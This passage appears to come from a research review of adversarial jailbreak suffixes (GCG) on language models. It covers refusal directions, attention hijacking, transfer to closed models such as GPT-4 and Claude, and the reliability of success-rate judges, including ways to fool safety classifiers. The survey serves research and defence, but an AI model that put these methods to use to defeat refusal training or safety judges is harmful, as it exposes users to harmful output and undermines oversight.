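Later work has complicated the idea that a single direction controls refusal. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) used gradient descent instead of averages to search for directions that stop refusal when removed and cause it when added. In Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models, they found groups of up to five perpendicular directions that still control refusal when mixed in any positive proportions. They call such a set of mixtures a cone.

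Perpendicular directions aren't necessarily separate mechanisms. Removing one often weakened another in later layers, so the researchers also searched for directions that could each be removed without changing the others anywhere in the model, and found several. In Gemma 2 2B, removing more of these directions together produced more harmful answers, and removing four or more had a larger effect than removing the direction found from averages.

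Suffixes can affect these other directions too. Wollschläger and colleagues used GCG to search for suffixes that would suppress one of the independent directions as well as make agreement likely, and the resulting suffixes jailbroke the model 36% of the time. Because the search targeted that direction, the test doesn't show that ordinary suffixes suppress it.

In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) compared eleven kinds of refusal, including refusals of requests that were incomplete or beyond the model's abilities. The directions for these refusals typically had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular. Yet adding almost any of these directions made the model refuse both harmful and harmless requests. The choice of direction mainly affected how the model worded the refusal.

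Joad and colleagues also removed a direction built from a mixture of all eleven kinds. Their three models then stopped refusing 70% to 87% of the harmful prompts they had refused before. The original finding therefore seems to hold in a weaker form, in which refusal involves several directions but one intervention can remove the large part they share.

According to *Minionese* (2026), Zhao and others showed in 2025 that models represent harmfulness along one direction, at the end of the user's instruction, and refusal along another, at the template tokens after it. A jailbreak can suppress the refusal signal without removing the harmfulness signal.

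*HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that asking Llama-3.1-8B to play an unrestricted character suppressed its refusal signal but not its harmfulness signal. Disguising a harmful request as code suppressed both, though the harmfulness signal partly returned as the model wrote its answer. Chua and colleagues didn't test suffixes, but the distinction between the two signals could reconcile two earlier findings. Arditi and colleagues found that a suffix strongly suppressed refusal, whereas an earlier study they cite found that suffixes hardly changed the model's representation of harm. Both can be right if the studies measured different signals.

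### Attention hijacking

A suffix can affect the template tokens only through attention, the part of each layer that carries information from earlier tokens to later ones. Each layer has several attention heads, and each head computes how much information to take from every earlier token. Arditi and colleagues examined the eight heads in Qwen 1.8B Chat that contributed most to the refusal direction. These heads normally drew on the harmful instruction. With the suffix added, they drew on the suffix instead, and their contribution to refusal fell sharply.

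Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) studied this effect across many suffixes in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*. They worked mostly on Gemma2-2B and repeated important tests on Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.1-8B. For Gemma, they collected 1,200 GCG suffixes, each made for a single instruction, and tried them on 741 harmful instructions. Most suffixes worked on more than 2% of the instructions, and the strongest worked on 20% to 60%.

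One experiment tested which route through the model mattered by blocking attention from the suffix to one group of later tokens at a time in 1,000 successful attacks on Gemma. Nearly every attack failed when the blocked group was the template tokens just before the answer, but attacks only occasionally failed when it was the opening words of the answer.

A suffix does more than make the model open with agreement. To test whether losing that opening explained why the blocked attacks failed, the researchers prefilled an agreeing phrase and blocked the same flow again. For most suffixes, more than 60% of the attacks still failed. This finding fits the results of Qi and colleagues' deeper training.

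They also ran the experiment in reverse. They paired 300 failed attacks with successful ones on the same instruction, and copied the attention layers' output at the template tokens from the successful run into the failed one. Most of the failed attacks then succeeded. So in Gemma2-2B, the flow from the suffix to the template tokens is necessary for the attack and, in most cases, sufficient.

These tokens seem important for safety more generally. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that harmful content shows much more clearly in the model's internal state at the tokens that open the assistant's turn than at the words of the answer.

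### Measuring dominance

Ben-Tov and colleagues then measured how much each part of the prompt contributes at the last template token. In layer $\ell$, attention adds a vector $Y^{(\ell)}$ to that token's activation. The vector is a sum of contributions from the tokens the model has read so far. If $Y_T^{(\ell)}$ is the contribution from a group of tokens *T*, such as the suffix, the group's dominance score is

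$$D_T^{(\ell)}=\frac{\langle Y_T^{(\ell)},\,Y^{(\ell)}\rangle}{\lVert Y^{(\ell)}\rVert^2}$$

The angle brackets stand for the dot product, and the scores of all the tokens add up to 1. Suppose the total is (4, 2), with (3, 2) coming from the suffix and (1, 0) from the instruction. The suffix's score is (3 × 4 + 2 × 2) / 20 = 0.8, and the instruction's is 0.2.

The researchers compared GCG suffixes with other endings of similar length, including random words, a fact about wombats and a handwritten order to begin with "Sure, here is". In the upper half of Gemma's layers, the GCG suffixes scored more than 1.5 times as high as the other endings. The harmful instruction's score was unusually low, especially in successful attacks, and the researchers call this effect hijacking.

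Suffixes that worked on more instructions (higher universality) also tended to hijack the model more strongly (higher dominance). Across 350 suffixes for Gemma, the rank correlation between dominance and universality was 0.55 at layer 20, one of the layers where the link was strongest. For Qwen, it reached 0.62 across 100 suffixes. Dominance therefore leaves much of the variation in universality unexplained. But the pattern held even among prompts that the model refused, so it isn't just a side effect of successful attacks.

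Two interventions suggest that the link is partly causal. When the researchers made GCG favour suffixes that drew more attention from the template tokens, the average suffix worked on 20.9% of instructions for Gemma, up from 11.2%. The figure rose from 2.1% to 9.5% for Llama, but only from 35.1% to 38.6% for Qwen, which is within the margin of error. When they weakened the strongest 1% of contributions from the user's message to the template tokens, the attack success rate fell from 60% to between 9% and 24% across the three models, which also suggests a possible defence.

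### How the explanations fit together

The three explanations can describe successive steps of one process. The suffix has the most influence on the template tokens, so less information from the harmful request reaches them. The refusal signal at those tokens stays weak, and the model is likely to begin by agreeing. Because refusal training has changed little beyond the opening of the model's responses, the model then continues with the harmful answer.

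No experiment has followed this whole process in one model. Arditi and colleagues came closest. They observed both the shift in attention and the drop in the refusal signal, but with only one suffix. Ben-Tov and colleagues measured how much the suffix contributed at the template tokens, but left open how that contribution relates to the refusal direction. Their blocking experiments show that the flow of information matters, but the claim that it works by weakening the refusal signal is still an inference, though a reasonable one.

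It is also unclear why a suffix keeps helping after the model has started to agree. Perhaps the model can draw on the template tokens throughout its answer, so a weak refusal signal there continues to affect what it writes. Chua and colleagues found that in some other jailbreaks the refusal signal returns strongly during the answer, but too late to change its course.

The evidence that a direction controls refusal covers models of up to 72 billion parameters, but the evidence on how suffixes work comes from much smaller ones. Ball and colleagues' largest model had 13 billion parameters, and the blocking experiments used one with about 2 billion. Suffixes may work differently on larger models. Wollschläger and colleagues found that larger Qwen2.5 models supported refusal cones with more dimensions, so a suffix might have more to suppress. Joad and colleagues make no claims about models with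 70 billion parameters or more.

None of these suffix experiments used a model that reasons at length before it answers, as gpt-oss does. In such a model, the tokens right after the template begin the reasoning rather than the answer, and that reasoning can still lead to a refusal. Panfilov and colleagues reported high success rates against GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, so suffixes can defeat a recent model from the gpt-oss family, but it is unknown whether they do so by the same mechanism.

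## Why do some suffixes work on models they were not made for?

GCG fits a suffix to the parameters of one model. Some of these suffixes also work on models with different parameters, for no obvious reason, though many don't. A few even work on closed models, whose developers sell access but keep the weights private. Researchers call this transfer, and they disagree about how common it is.

People disagree about transfer partly because they use the word for three different results. A suffix made for one request may work on other requests to the same model, which makes it universal. A suffix made on one open-weight model may work on a different open-weight model, or it may work on a closed one. Success with new requests doesn't imply success on new models, because the new requests still go to the model the suffix was fitted to.

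Closed models are the hardest to study because an attack can fail for reasons unrelated to the model's guardrail. *Stronger Universal and Transferable Attacks by Suppressing Refusals* (Huang, Shah and colleagues, 2025) reports 2,500 jailbreak attempts on OpenAI's o1-mini. A filter stopped 1,023 of them, the model refused 939, and 538 succeeded.

### From Vicuna to GPT-4

Zou and colleagues made three suffixes for their transfer test. They searched for two of them on Vicuna-7B and Vicuna-13B together, and for the third on those models plus two sizes of Guanaco, another open-weight chat model. Each search used 25 requests, and they then tried the suffixes on 388 new ones. The table shows the percentage of new requests that the closed models complied with.

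| Added to the request | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.8 | 8.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| An order to begin with "Sure, here's" | 5.7 | 13.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Better of the two Vicuna suffixes | 34.3 | 34.5 | 2.6 | 0.0 | 31.7 |
| Vicuna and Guanaco suffix | 47.4 | 29.1 | 37.6 | 1.8 | 36.1 |
| All three suffixes joined together | 79.6 | 24.2 | 38.4 | 1.3 | 14.4 |
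| Success with at least one of these | 86.6 | 46.9 | 47.9 | 2.1 | 66.0 |

The same few strings got past GPT-3.5 on 86.6% of the requests and past Claude 2 on 2.1%. Trying several suffixes raised the success rate on every model. Joining them into one long suffix raised it for GPT-3.5 but lowered it for GPT-4, which often failed to interpret the longer input and responded with a request for clarification. The researchers counted PaLM 2 results more leniently, recording a success if any of eight replies to a prompt complied. The paper's text gives combined rates of 87.9% for GPT-3.5 and 53.6% for GPT-4, slightly higher than those in its table.

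Transfer between open-weight models was often stronger. Suffixes made only on Vicuna-7B nearly always worked on larger Vicuna models. Suffixes made on several models succeeded close to 100% of the time on several models not used in the search, but did markedly worse on ChatGLM-6B. Zou and colleagues couldn't explain the difference and left the question to later work.

### How much depends on the target

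Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, tested transfer among 13 open-weight models and found it inconsistent. Much depended on how developers had trained the models. Those that had learned to refuse only from example conversations looked safe when asked directly, but were easy to jailbreak with suffixes. Models that had gone through preference training, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, were extremely hard to jailbreak, even with a suffix made on the model itself.

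The title refers to universality across models, not across requests. Most suffixes made on the models trained only on examples worked on new requests from five subject areas. The claim about preference training is too strong as a general rule, because Meta trained Llama 2 on human preferences and Zou and colleagues' suffix for that model worked on 84% of new requests.

Huang and colleagues made one GCG suffix for each of 50 AdvBench requests, using a single model for each suffix. They then tried every suffix on all 50 requests and on five open-weight models. On Llama 2, the suffixes worked on the requests they were made for only 34% of the time, but the best suffix worked on 88% of all the requests. On Llama 3, the figures were 2% and 18%. So a suffix made for one request on one model can be universal, although fewer than a tenth of the suffixes were universal.

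The next table gives the success rate of the best suffix for each pair of models, in per cent.

| Made on | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Mistral v0.1 | Mistral v0.2 | Vicuna v1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 88 | 0 | 34 | 56 | 80 |
| Llama 3 | 0 | 18 | 26 | 84 | 94 |
| Mistral v0.1 | 4 | 0 | 82 | 94 | 100 |
| Mistral v0.2 | 2 | 2 | 80 | 92 | 92 |
| Vicuna v1.5 | 2 | 2 | 42 | 82 | 80 |

Almost every suffix worked on Vicuna, but hardly any suffixes made on other models worked on either Llama model. For example, one suffix from Mistral v0.1 worked on every request to Vicuna, while no suffix from Mistral v0.1 worked on any request to Llama 3. This matches the inconsistent transfer that Meade and colleagues described, so the two papers' results are much more similar than their titles suggest.

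Huang and colleagues also raised their success rates by picking the best of 50 suffixes separately for each pair of models, based on the target's own replies. An attacker doing the same would have to send the target 2,500 prompts, which is easy with a downloaded model but conspicuous on a hosted service. Luck also raises the rates somewhat. If each of 50 suffixes had a true success rate of 10%, the best would typically score about 20% on a set of 50 requests. That effect is far too small to explain rates above 80%, and suffixes made on Llama 2 still did well in a separate test on new requests.

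The measured success rate also depends on the judge. Huang and colleagues used Llama Guard 2, a model trained to recognise unsafe content, and found that looking only for refusal phrases tends to overstate success. That method would have counted GPT-4's requests for clarification as successful attacks. On one set of jailbreaks against GPT-4o, one trained judge classified 44% as successful and another 56%. The judge and the selection were the same throughout the table, so the differences within it come from the models.

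Surprisingly, a suffix made for one request can work better on others, and Huang and colleagues suggest three reasons. First, GCG's results vary widely from run to run, and picking the best of many suffixes exploits that variation. Second, some requests are better starting points. Over ten runs, suffixes made for the best five requests did significantly better than those made for the worst five. Third, the usual target opening may make the search settle on a poor solution for the request it is working on. The 88% on Llama 2 also shows that a strong universal suffix doesn't require averaging over many requests, as Zou and colleagues did.

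### Models that learned from other models

One explanation for transfer is that the models learned from the same material. Vicuna's developers fine-tuned it on conversations people had with ChatGPT, so it learned to imitate GPT-3.5. This training on another model's outputs, called distillation, would explain why suffixes made on Vicuna worked much better on the GPT models than on Claude.

Zou and colleagues' other results fit this explanation less well. The Vicuna suffixes also worked on PaLM 2, though the eight replies per prompt helped. Of all the source models they compared, Llama models fine-tuned on Claude's outputs produced the suffixes with the highest average success on closed models. The average doesn't show whether the advantage came from results on the Claude models or on the others.

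Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, tested the effect of distillation directly. They began by measuring how similarly 20 open-weight models, from half a billion to 70 billion parameters, represent ordinary text. They ran each model on 10,000 harmless prompts and recorded an activation for each prompt. For every prompt they then listed the 100 others whose activations were closest. If $G$ and $G'$ are the sets of all such pairs of neighbours in two models, the similarity of the models is

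$$\frac{|G\cap G'|}{|G\cup G'|}$$

The measure is 1 if every neighbour is the same in both models and 0 if none are. Scaling or rotating one model's activations does not change it. Because the prompts are harmless, it also provides little information about refusal.

They compared this similarity with transfer between all 380 ordered pairs of models, using 33 kinds of jailbreak on 313 requests. They measured a jailbreak's strength on the source model by averaging a judge's scores for ten replies, then checked how well that strength predicted success on the target. The prediction was always good for very similar models, but ranged from good to poor for dissimilar ones. Similarity and prediction quality were more closely linked among models with at least 14 billion parameters. However, the test covered jailbreaks in general, and it measured whether the same ones succeed on both models, not how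 many succeed.

To make models more alike, the researchers took three pairs from different families and, in each pair, trained one model, the student, on the other's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions. They mixed in 5,120 of the student's own refusals so that it would keep its guardrail. Training Qwen-2.5 14B on Gemma-2 27B's answers raised their similarity from 0.28 to 0.42, which means that the overlap between their neighbour lists rose from about 44% to about 59%.

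Jailbreaks that were strong on the student then worked better on the model it had imitated, in all three pairs. The researchers also made GCG suffixes on each student before and after the training, and the later ones always transferred better. This is the most direct evidence that distillation makes suffixes transfer. The result is worrying for developers of closed models because an attacker could collect the harmless answers without sending a suspicious-looking request.

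It is less certain that shared representations are the reason suffixes transfer. Similarity rose sharply early in training and then levelled off, but the gains in transfer didn't follow the same curve. Angell and colleagues point out that they measured similarity in a single layer, whereas a jailbreak depends on the whole model. Distillation also changes other things, such as the wording of the student model's answers, and any of these changes could help a suffix transfer.

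Subhash, Bialas and colleagues (2023) proposed a different idea in *Why do universal adversarial attacks work on large language models?* They found that a model's representation of a gibberish trigger was close to its representations of the text the trigger was meant to produce and of unseen text with a similar meaning. The model may therefore treat the gibberish as meaningful. If two models represent meaning in similar ways, the same gibberish could have a similar meaning in both, but Subhash and colleagues didn't test this and called transfer an open problem.

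### Three geometric predictors

Ball and colleagues asked which properties of a request and a suffix predict success when the suffix was made for something else. They used the 10,000 suffixes per model mentioned earlier, 100 for each of 100 requests. Three of the properties they measured are based on the refusal direction.

Let $\hat r$ be that direction, scaled to length 1. Let $a$ be the activation at the end of the request alone and $a'$ the activation with the suffix added. Apart from the scaling, the three quantities are

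$$c=\hat r\cdot a$$

$$\Delta=\hat r\cdot a-\hat r\cdot a'$$

$$\delta=\big\lVert (a'-a)-\hat r\,\big(\hat r\cdot(a'-a)\big)\big\rVert$$

Ball and colleagues call *c* the refusal connectivity. It measures how strongly the request triggers the refusal signal without a suffix. The suffix push, Δ, is how far the suffix lowers that signal. The orthogonal shift, δ, is how far the suffix moves the activation in all other directions.

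In the earlier two-number example, a suffix moved a harmful request's activation from (5, 6) to (6, −0.5), which lowered the signal from 7.8 to 3.2. The refusal connectivity is the starting signal, 7.8, and the suffix push is the drop, 4.6. The orthogonal shift is 4.7, the distance the activation moves at right angles to $\hat r$.

For each model, the researchers took 990,000 combinations of a suffix and a request it wasn't made for, and used Llama-3-70B to judge whether each attack succeeded. They then fitted a logistic regression to estimate how each quantity changes the odds of success, adjusting for how easy each request is to attack and how strong each suffix is. The table gives the coefficients from the regression that includes all three quantities. The last column is for suffixes made on Llama 3.2 and used on Qwen.

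| Predictor | Qwen 2.5 3B | Vicuna 13B | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.2 to Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal connectivity | −1.29 | −4.85 | −1.38 | −0.18 (not significant) | −1.26 |
| Suffix push | 3.05 | 3.45 | 3.61 | 1.06 | 1.34 |
| Orthogonal shift | 0.29 | −0.78 | −0.28 | 0.53 | 0.53 |

A coefficient of 3.05 means that raising the suffix push by one standard deviation multiplies the odds of success by about 21, if the other quantities are at their averages. This would raise a 2% chance of success to about 30%. Suffix push was the strongest predictor for every model except Vicuna, where the request's refusal connectivity mattered more. The orthogonal shift had a weaker effect, and its sign differed between models. Refusal connectivity is a less dependable predictor than it appears in the table, because on its own it predicted success only for Vicuna.

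Ball and colleagues found that similarity in meaning between two requests has only a weak effect on how well a suffix carries over from one to the other. This similarity explained less than 5% of the variation in success in every model.

There is much less evidence on transfer between models. The researchers studied one pair, Llama 3.2 and Qwen. Suffixes made on Llama 3.2, which is harder to jailbreak, worked better on Qwen than Qwen's suffixes did on Llama 3.2. The predictors had much the same effects on transfer from Llama 3.2 to Qwen as they did within Qwen. So few attacks succeeded in the other direction that the regression detected no effect. Huang and colleagues' results show a similar asymmetry in transfer between Llama 3 and Mistral.

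The refusal direction seems to depend little on how it is measured. *AnchorRep* (2026), which proposes a defence against transfer, computed it for Llama-3-8B in several ways. After any single change to the procedure, the new direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.94 with the original.

### Changing the predictors

A correlation doesn't show that a larger suffix push causes transfer, so Ball and colleagues tried to change the quantities. They first had Vicuna rephrase each request ten times and found that versions with a weaker refusal signal were only slightly easier to jailbreak. The correlation between the signal and the success rate was −0.08 for Qwen and −0.18 for Llama 3.2.

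They then changed GCG's loss on Llama 3.2 to reward a larger suffix push, and tried every new suffix on all 20 requests. The success rate rose from 1.4% to 2.1%. When they rewarded the orthogonal shift instead, it rose from 1.5% to 2.7%, but that test was much smaller, with only 53 successes. When the reward was too strong, the attack did worse than ordinary GCG. Both increases are for the best of six settings, and the experiment tested only transfer between requests, on a single small model. The results offer modest support for a causal link.

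Huang and colleagues saw a much larger effect. They made suffixes on Llama 3 with a version of GCG that also suppresses the refusal signal, and tested each on the request it was made for. Success rose from 2% to 58% on Llama 3 itself, from 12% to 82% on Vicuna, from 8% to 90% on Mistral v0.2, and from 0% to 8% on Llama 2. The new version also used a different target text, but it still reached 50% on Llama 3 with an ordinary agreeing opening as the target, so suppressing the refusal signal accounts for most of the gain on that model.

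The two experiments used different models, requests and ways of suppressing the signal, so it isn't clear why one effect was so much larger. Together, they suggest that a suffix transfers better when it targets refusal in general and not just the wording of one reply. Huang and colleagues' success rates don't show whether the refusal signal also fell in Vicuna and Mistral, as it should if the suffixes work the same way in each model.

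### Suffixes that fit one model too closely

Running the search for longer can also make a suffix less transferable. In one of Zou and colleagues' runs, success on closed models rose during the first half of the search and then fell, even though the loss on the source models was still falling slightly. Late in the search, GCG was overfitting the suffix to details of the source models that other models didn't share. Lin, Han and colleagues (2025), who studied how attacks change a model's perception of the user's intent in *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Jailbreaking Attacks*, also trace failed transfer to a suffix's dependence on its source model.

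Even small changes to a model can stop a suffix from working. *Snare* (2026) compared models before and after LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small number of added parameters, and found that suffixes made on the original model largely stopped working on the adapted one. An attacker who prepares a suffix on a public model may therefore fail against a company that has fine-tuned its own copy. But *Snare* is about defending models against suffixes, so ordinary fine-tuning for a business task might offer less protection.

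### Transfer to newer closed models

GPT-3.5 has remained an easy target since 2023, but newer closed models are much harder to attack. In Huang and colleagues' tests, the best plain GCG suffixes worked on 50% to 92% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo, depending on the source model, but on at most 2% for GPT-4, 6% for GPT-4o and 10% for GPT-4o-mini. *TAO-Attack* (2026) shows the same gap. A universal suffix made on Vicuna-7B with an improved search worked on 82% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo, but success rates on GPT-4 Turbo and two Gemini Flash models were low.

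Huang and colleagues also report much higher rates, including 76% on GPT-4o and 66% on o3-mini, using a method that starts with a jailbreak written by a person. That method already reached 56% on GPT-4o without their improvement. Their improved version of GCG, which doesn't start with a human-written jailbreak, reached 22%. The higher rates are therefore mostly evidence about readable jailbreaks rather than gibberish strings.

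*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) is the clearest recent test of suffixes on newer closed models. The researchers made GCG suffixes on Qwen3-4B and kept the cases where the attack had worked on that model. On the much larger Qwen3-235B, suffixes made for one task succeeded 24.4% of the time and universal ones 29.6%. On GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both kinds succeeded less than 2% of the time. Universal suffixes succeeded more often on Gemini 2.5 Flash, at 7.7%. These attacks were prompt injections, so the rates for jailbreaks could differ.

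Some results suggest the opposite. *SlotGCG* (2026) reports effective transfer from Vicuna-7B to GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at rates similar to or higher than those of 2023. Its tokens can go inside the request as well as after it, so they aren't strictly suffixes. *SALSA*, the suffix generator described earlier, reached 99% on GPT-3.5 Turbo after learning from suffixes made on Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1. An older generator, AmpleGCG-Plus, reached 22% on GPT-4o in a version that also drew on Vicuna and Guanaco, and its success depended heavily on the choice of source models. Generators can produce many suffixes for each request, so their rates aren't comparable with those for a single string.

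*SALSA* takes such results as evidence that suffixes exploit a structure many models share. The prompt injection results suggest instead that most suffixes are specific to one family of models. Both can be partly right, since a generator that learns from several families may learn what they have in common, while running GCG on one small Qwen model does not select for features shared with other families.

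Other jailbreaks carry over to recent closed models more readily. *ContextualJailbreak* (2026) took 40 invented conversations, all readable and without suffixes, that had worked on the open-weight gpt-oss-120b and replayed them word for word on closed models. Seven drew seriously harmful answers from Claude Opus 4.7 and six from Claude Sonnet 4.6. The rates were far higher on the OpenAI and Google models tested.

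In September 2026 Matt Fredrikson, one of Zou's co-authors and now head of the security company Gray Swan AI, discussed jailbreaks found on small open-weight models. According to CyberScoop's *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards*, these jailbreaks "transferred straight to frontier systems". CyberScoop's summary of the interview doesn't identify them as suffixes and gives no models, dates or success rates, so it isn't evidence that suffixes work on current closed models.

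## How exposed are today's open-weight models, and how is success counted?

An attack's success rate depends on the requests, the number of attempts and the judge, as well as on the model, so it means little without those details. Three papers that ran GCG against versions of Vicuna-7B reported widely different rates. Zou and colleagues got past the guardrail on 99% of instructions in 2023. Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan (2026) reached 91% in *Beyond Suffixes*, and *SALSA*, from November 2026, reports 21%.

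### The requests

Most suffix papers use one of three public test sets. AdvBench comes from the GCG paper. HarmBench has 400 requests in several categories, and some requests come with a background passage. JailbreakBench has 100 requests, along with a standard prompt for a model that acts as judge and a store of jailbreaks that other researchers can replay.

The same attack can succeed much more often on one test set than on another. In Qi and colleagues' tests on Llama-2-7B-Chat, GCG succeeded almost twice as often on AdvBench as on HEx-PHI. Public test sets also become less informative over time. *AI Safety Study for DeepSeek V4, Kimi K2.6, and Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), which the cloud company Ubicloud commissioned from the firm Superagent, points out that developers tune their models against published requests. A good score may mean that the model is safe, or only that it was tuned against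 the test requests.

### The judge

The simplest judge is a list of stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "I cannot". The program counts an attack as a success if the answer contains none of them. Such an answer can still be useless. The model may promise a plan but supply only headings, repeat the question, or drift into gibberish. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) recounts that 2024 work on StrongREJECT, a test with its own automatic judge, found many jailbreaks with high reported success rates to be "empty" in this way.

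*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) compares several judges with human labels. The refusal-phrase rule from the GCG paper matched the human labels on about 80% of answers and counted 23% of harmless answers as jailbreaks. GPT-4 matched them on 88%, close to the human annotators' own score.

Most researchers now use a model to judge the answers, either a classifier trained for the task or a general chat model with written grading instructions. Gao tested one classifier and three small chat models on 596 human-labelled answers from many models and many kinds of attack.

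Two numbers describe each judge. Precision is the share of the answers it flags that really are harmful, and recall is the share of the harmful answers that it flags. Together they determine how far a reported success rate will be from the true one:

$$\text{reported rate}=\text{true rate}\times\frac{\text{recall}}{\text{precision}}$$

Gao's figures imply that people labelled about 270 of the 596 answers as harmful, a true rate of 45%. The last column of the table applies the formula to that rate.

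| Judge | Precision | Recall | Success rate it would report |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 0.835 | 0.974 | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.810 | 0.648 | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.940 | 0.174 | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.889 | 0.059 | 3% |

So a paper could report a success rate of 3% or 53% for the same set of answers. Gao acknowledges that the chat models might have done better with other instructions. None of them was as capable as GPT-4o, which many researchers use.

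Gao suggests multiplying a reported rate by the judge's precision to remove false alarms. This works for the HarmBench classifier, lowering its rate from 53% to 44%. But it makes the rate measured by Phi-3.5-mini less accurate, reducing it from 36% to 29%, because that judge's main fault is missing harmful answers.

False alarms matter most when a model is hard to attack. The HarmBench classifier wrongly flagged about 16% of the harmless answers in Gao's test. If a model really complied with 2% of requests and the classifier wrongly flagged 16% of the other answers, the measured success rate would be about 18%. The real error would probably be smaller, since most answers from such a model are plain refusals, which are easy to recognise. Even so, a low measured success rate may consist largely of false alarms.

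### Fooling the judge

Gao also took answers that the judges had correctly flagged and put a one-sentence refusal in front of them, leaving the harmful text unchanged. The chat models reversed between 39% and 88% of their verdicts. The classifier reversed only 0.4%, but its weights are public, so Gao could run GCG against it. Adding the resulting adversarial suffixes to the answers reversed 21 of 30 verdicts.

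An attack can also exploit a judge unintentionally. Some search methods use a judge's score to decide which strings to keep, so they favour strings that produce answers that judge scores as harmful, whether or not the answers are harmful.

Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, studied how often this kind of error occurs. They ran five attacks, including GCG, on four open-weight models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, and used StrongREJECT's judge to pick out the successes. People then checked 6,642 of those supposed successes. They rated 1,437 as harmful and 5,205 as harmless, so the judge was right about 22% of the time. (The paper prints the two percentages the wrong way round, but its description of the ratings fits the counts.)

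The researchers then tried four other judges on a sample split evenly between harmful and harmless answers. On average, these judges did only slightly better than chance.

By contrast, Ball and colleagues found that their judge, Llama-3-70B with the JailbreakBench prompt, agreed with people 98.65% of the time on answers to requests with GCG suffixes. The results don't necessarily conflict, because Schwinn and colleagues looked only at answers that one judge had already marked as successful attacks, which leaves out the easy refusals. In an experiment where 2% of attacks succeed, a judge that marked every attack as failed would agree with people 98% of the time. High agreement is therefore reassuring only if the sample contains enough successful attacks.

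Human labels have limits too. Schwinn and colleagues asked people to rate whether the model tried to comply, not whether its answer was correct, so malicious code that would never run still counted as harmful. In Gao's check of 80 answers, the added refusal sentence misled one of the two human annotators twice.

Whether an attack counts as a success also depends on which part of the output the judge reads. Reasoning models produce a trace of their thinking before the answer, and many services return it to the user. In tests for Ubicloud, Nemotron 3 Ultra refused a request in its answer but worked through the forbidden material in its trace. A judge that reads only the answer would record this as a refusal.

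Prompt injection is easier to score. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* used simulated email, banking and travel systems, and a program checked afterwards whether the agent had sent the message or moved the money, so no judge had to interpret what the model wrote.

### Repeated attempts

An attacker who fails can usually try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, the probability of at least one success in *n* attempts is

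$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, an attacker has a 40% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, 64% in twenty and over 99% in a hundred. For the same attack on the same model, a paper that allows one attempt could report a 5% success rate, while a paper that allows twenty could report 64%.

According to the International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025), sophisticated attackers get past safeguards about half the time when they have ten attempts. Ten independent attempts would give that result if each had about a 7% chance of success, so a test that allowed only one attempt would make the same safeguards look strong.

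The same arithmetic applies to programs that generate suffixes. *SALSA* reached a 99% success rate on GPT-3.5 Turbo with 100 suffixes per request. If the suffixes succeeded independently, each would need only a 4.5% chance of success to produce that rate. AmpleGCG-Plus reached 22% on GPT-4o, also with 100 suffixes per request, which under the same assumption would require a 0.25% chance for each suffix.

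Real attempts are rarely independent, because some requests are easier than others. If an attack always works on 5% of requests and never on the rest, its success rate is 5% after one attempt and still 5% after twenty. For an attacker who repeats the same attack, the formula gives an upper limit, and the true success rate is lower. An attacker who changes methods after each failure may do better.

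Repetition also multiplies the judge's mistakes. If a model never complies but the judge wrongly flags 1% of its answers, then after 100 attempts per request the judge will have flagged at least one answer for 63% of the requests, and the model will look badly exposed. One attack that Schwinn and colleagues studied makes up to 10,000 attempts per request. They found that results became more reliable when they required several flagged answers per request instead of one.

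Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many claims about which system is safer, or which attack is stronger, rest on success rates that can't be meaningfully compared. Differences within one experiment, where the requests, budget and judge stay the same, are usually better evidence than differences between papers.

### GCG on three recent models

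Tan and colleagues published one such experiment in September 2025. They ran GCG on three open-weight models, using AdvBench and a set of coding requests written by GPT-4o. They repeated each attack ten times and averaged the results, so the extra runs didn't raise the success rate. The table gives that rate in per cent, first as scored by the refusal-phrase rule and then as judged by GPT-4o.

| Model | AdvBench, phrases | AdvBench, GPT-4o | Coding, phrases | Coding, GPT-4o |
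|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 93.3 | 62.6 | 92.7 | 66.1 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 68.7 | 39.9 | 80.6 | 63.4 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | – | 4.0 | – | 12.3 |

On both smaller models, the AdvBench success rate was about 30 percentage points lower when GPT-4o judged the answers than when any answer without a stock refusal phrase counted as a success. The researchers gave no refusal-phrase figures for GPT-OSS-20B because its reasoning rarely contains those phrases, so almost everything it wrote would have counted as a success.

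Coding requests got past the guardrail more easily than AdvBench requests, most clearly on Llama-3.2-1B and GPT-OSS-20B. Tan and colleagues suggest that models that reason about safety have more trouble recognising harmful intent in programming tasks.

Success fell steeply as the models got larger. The researchers attribute this to size, because they think the search can get stuck in more places on a larger model's loss. But the three models also differ in developer and safety training, and only GPT-OSS-20B reasons before it answers. The searches were also short, which could be a greater handicap on a larger model.

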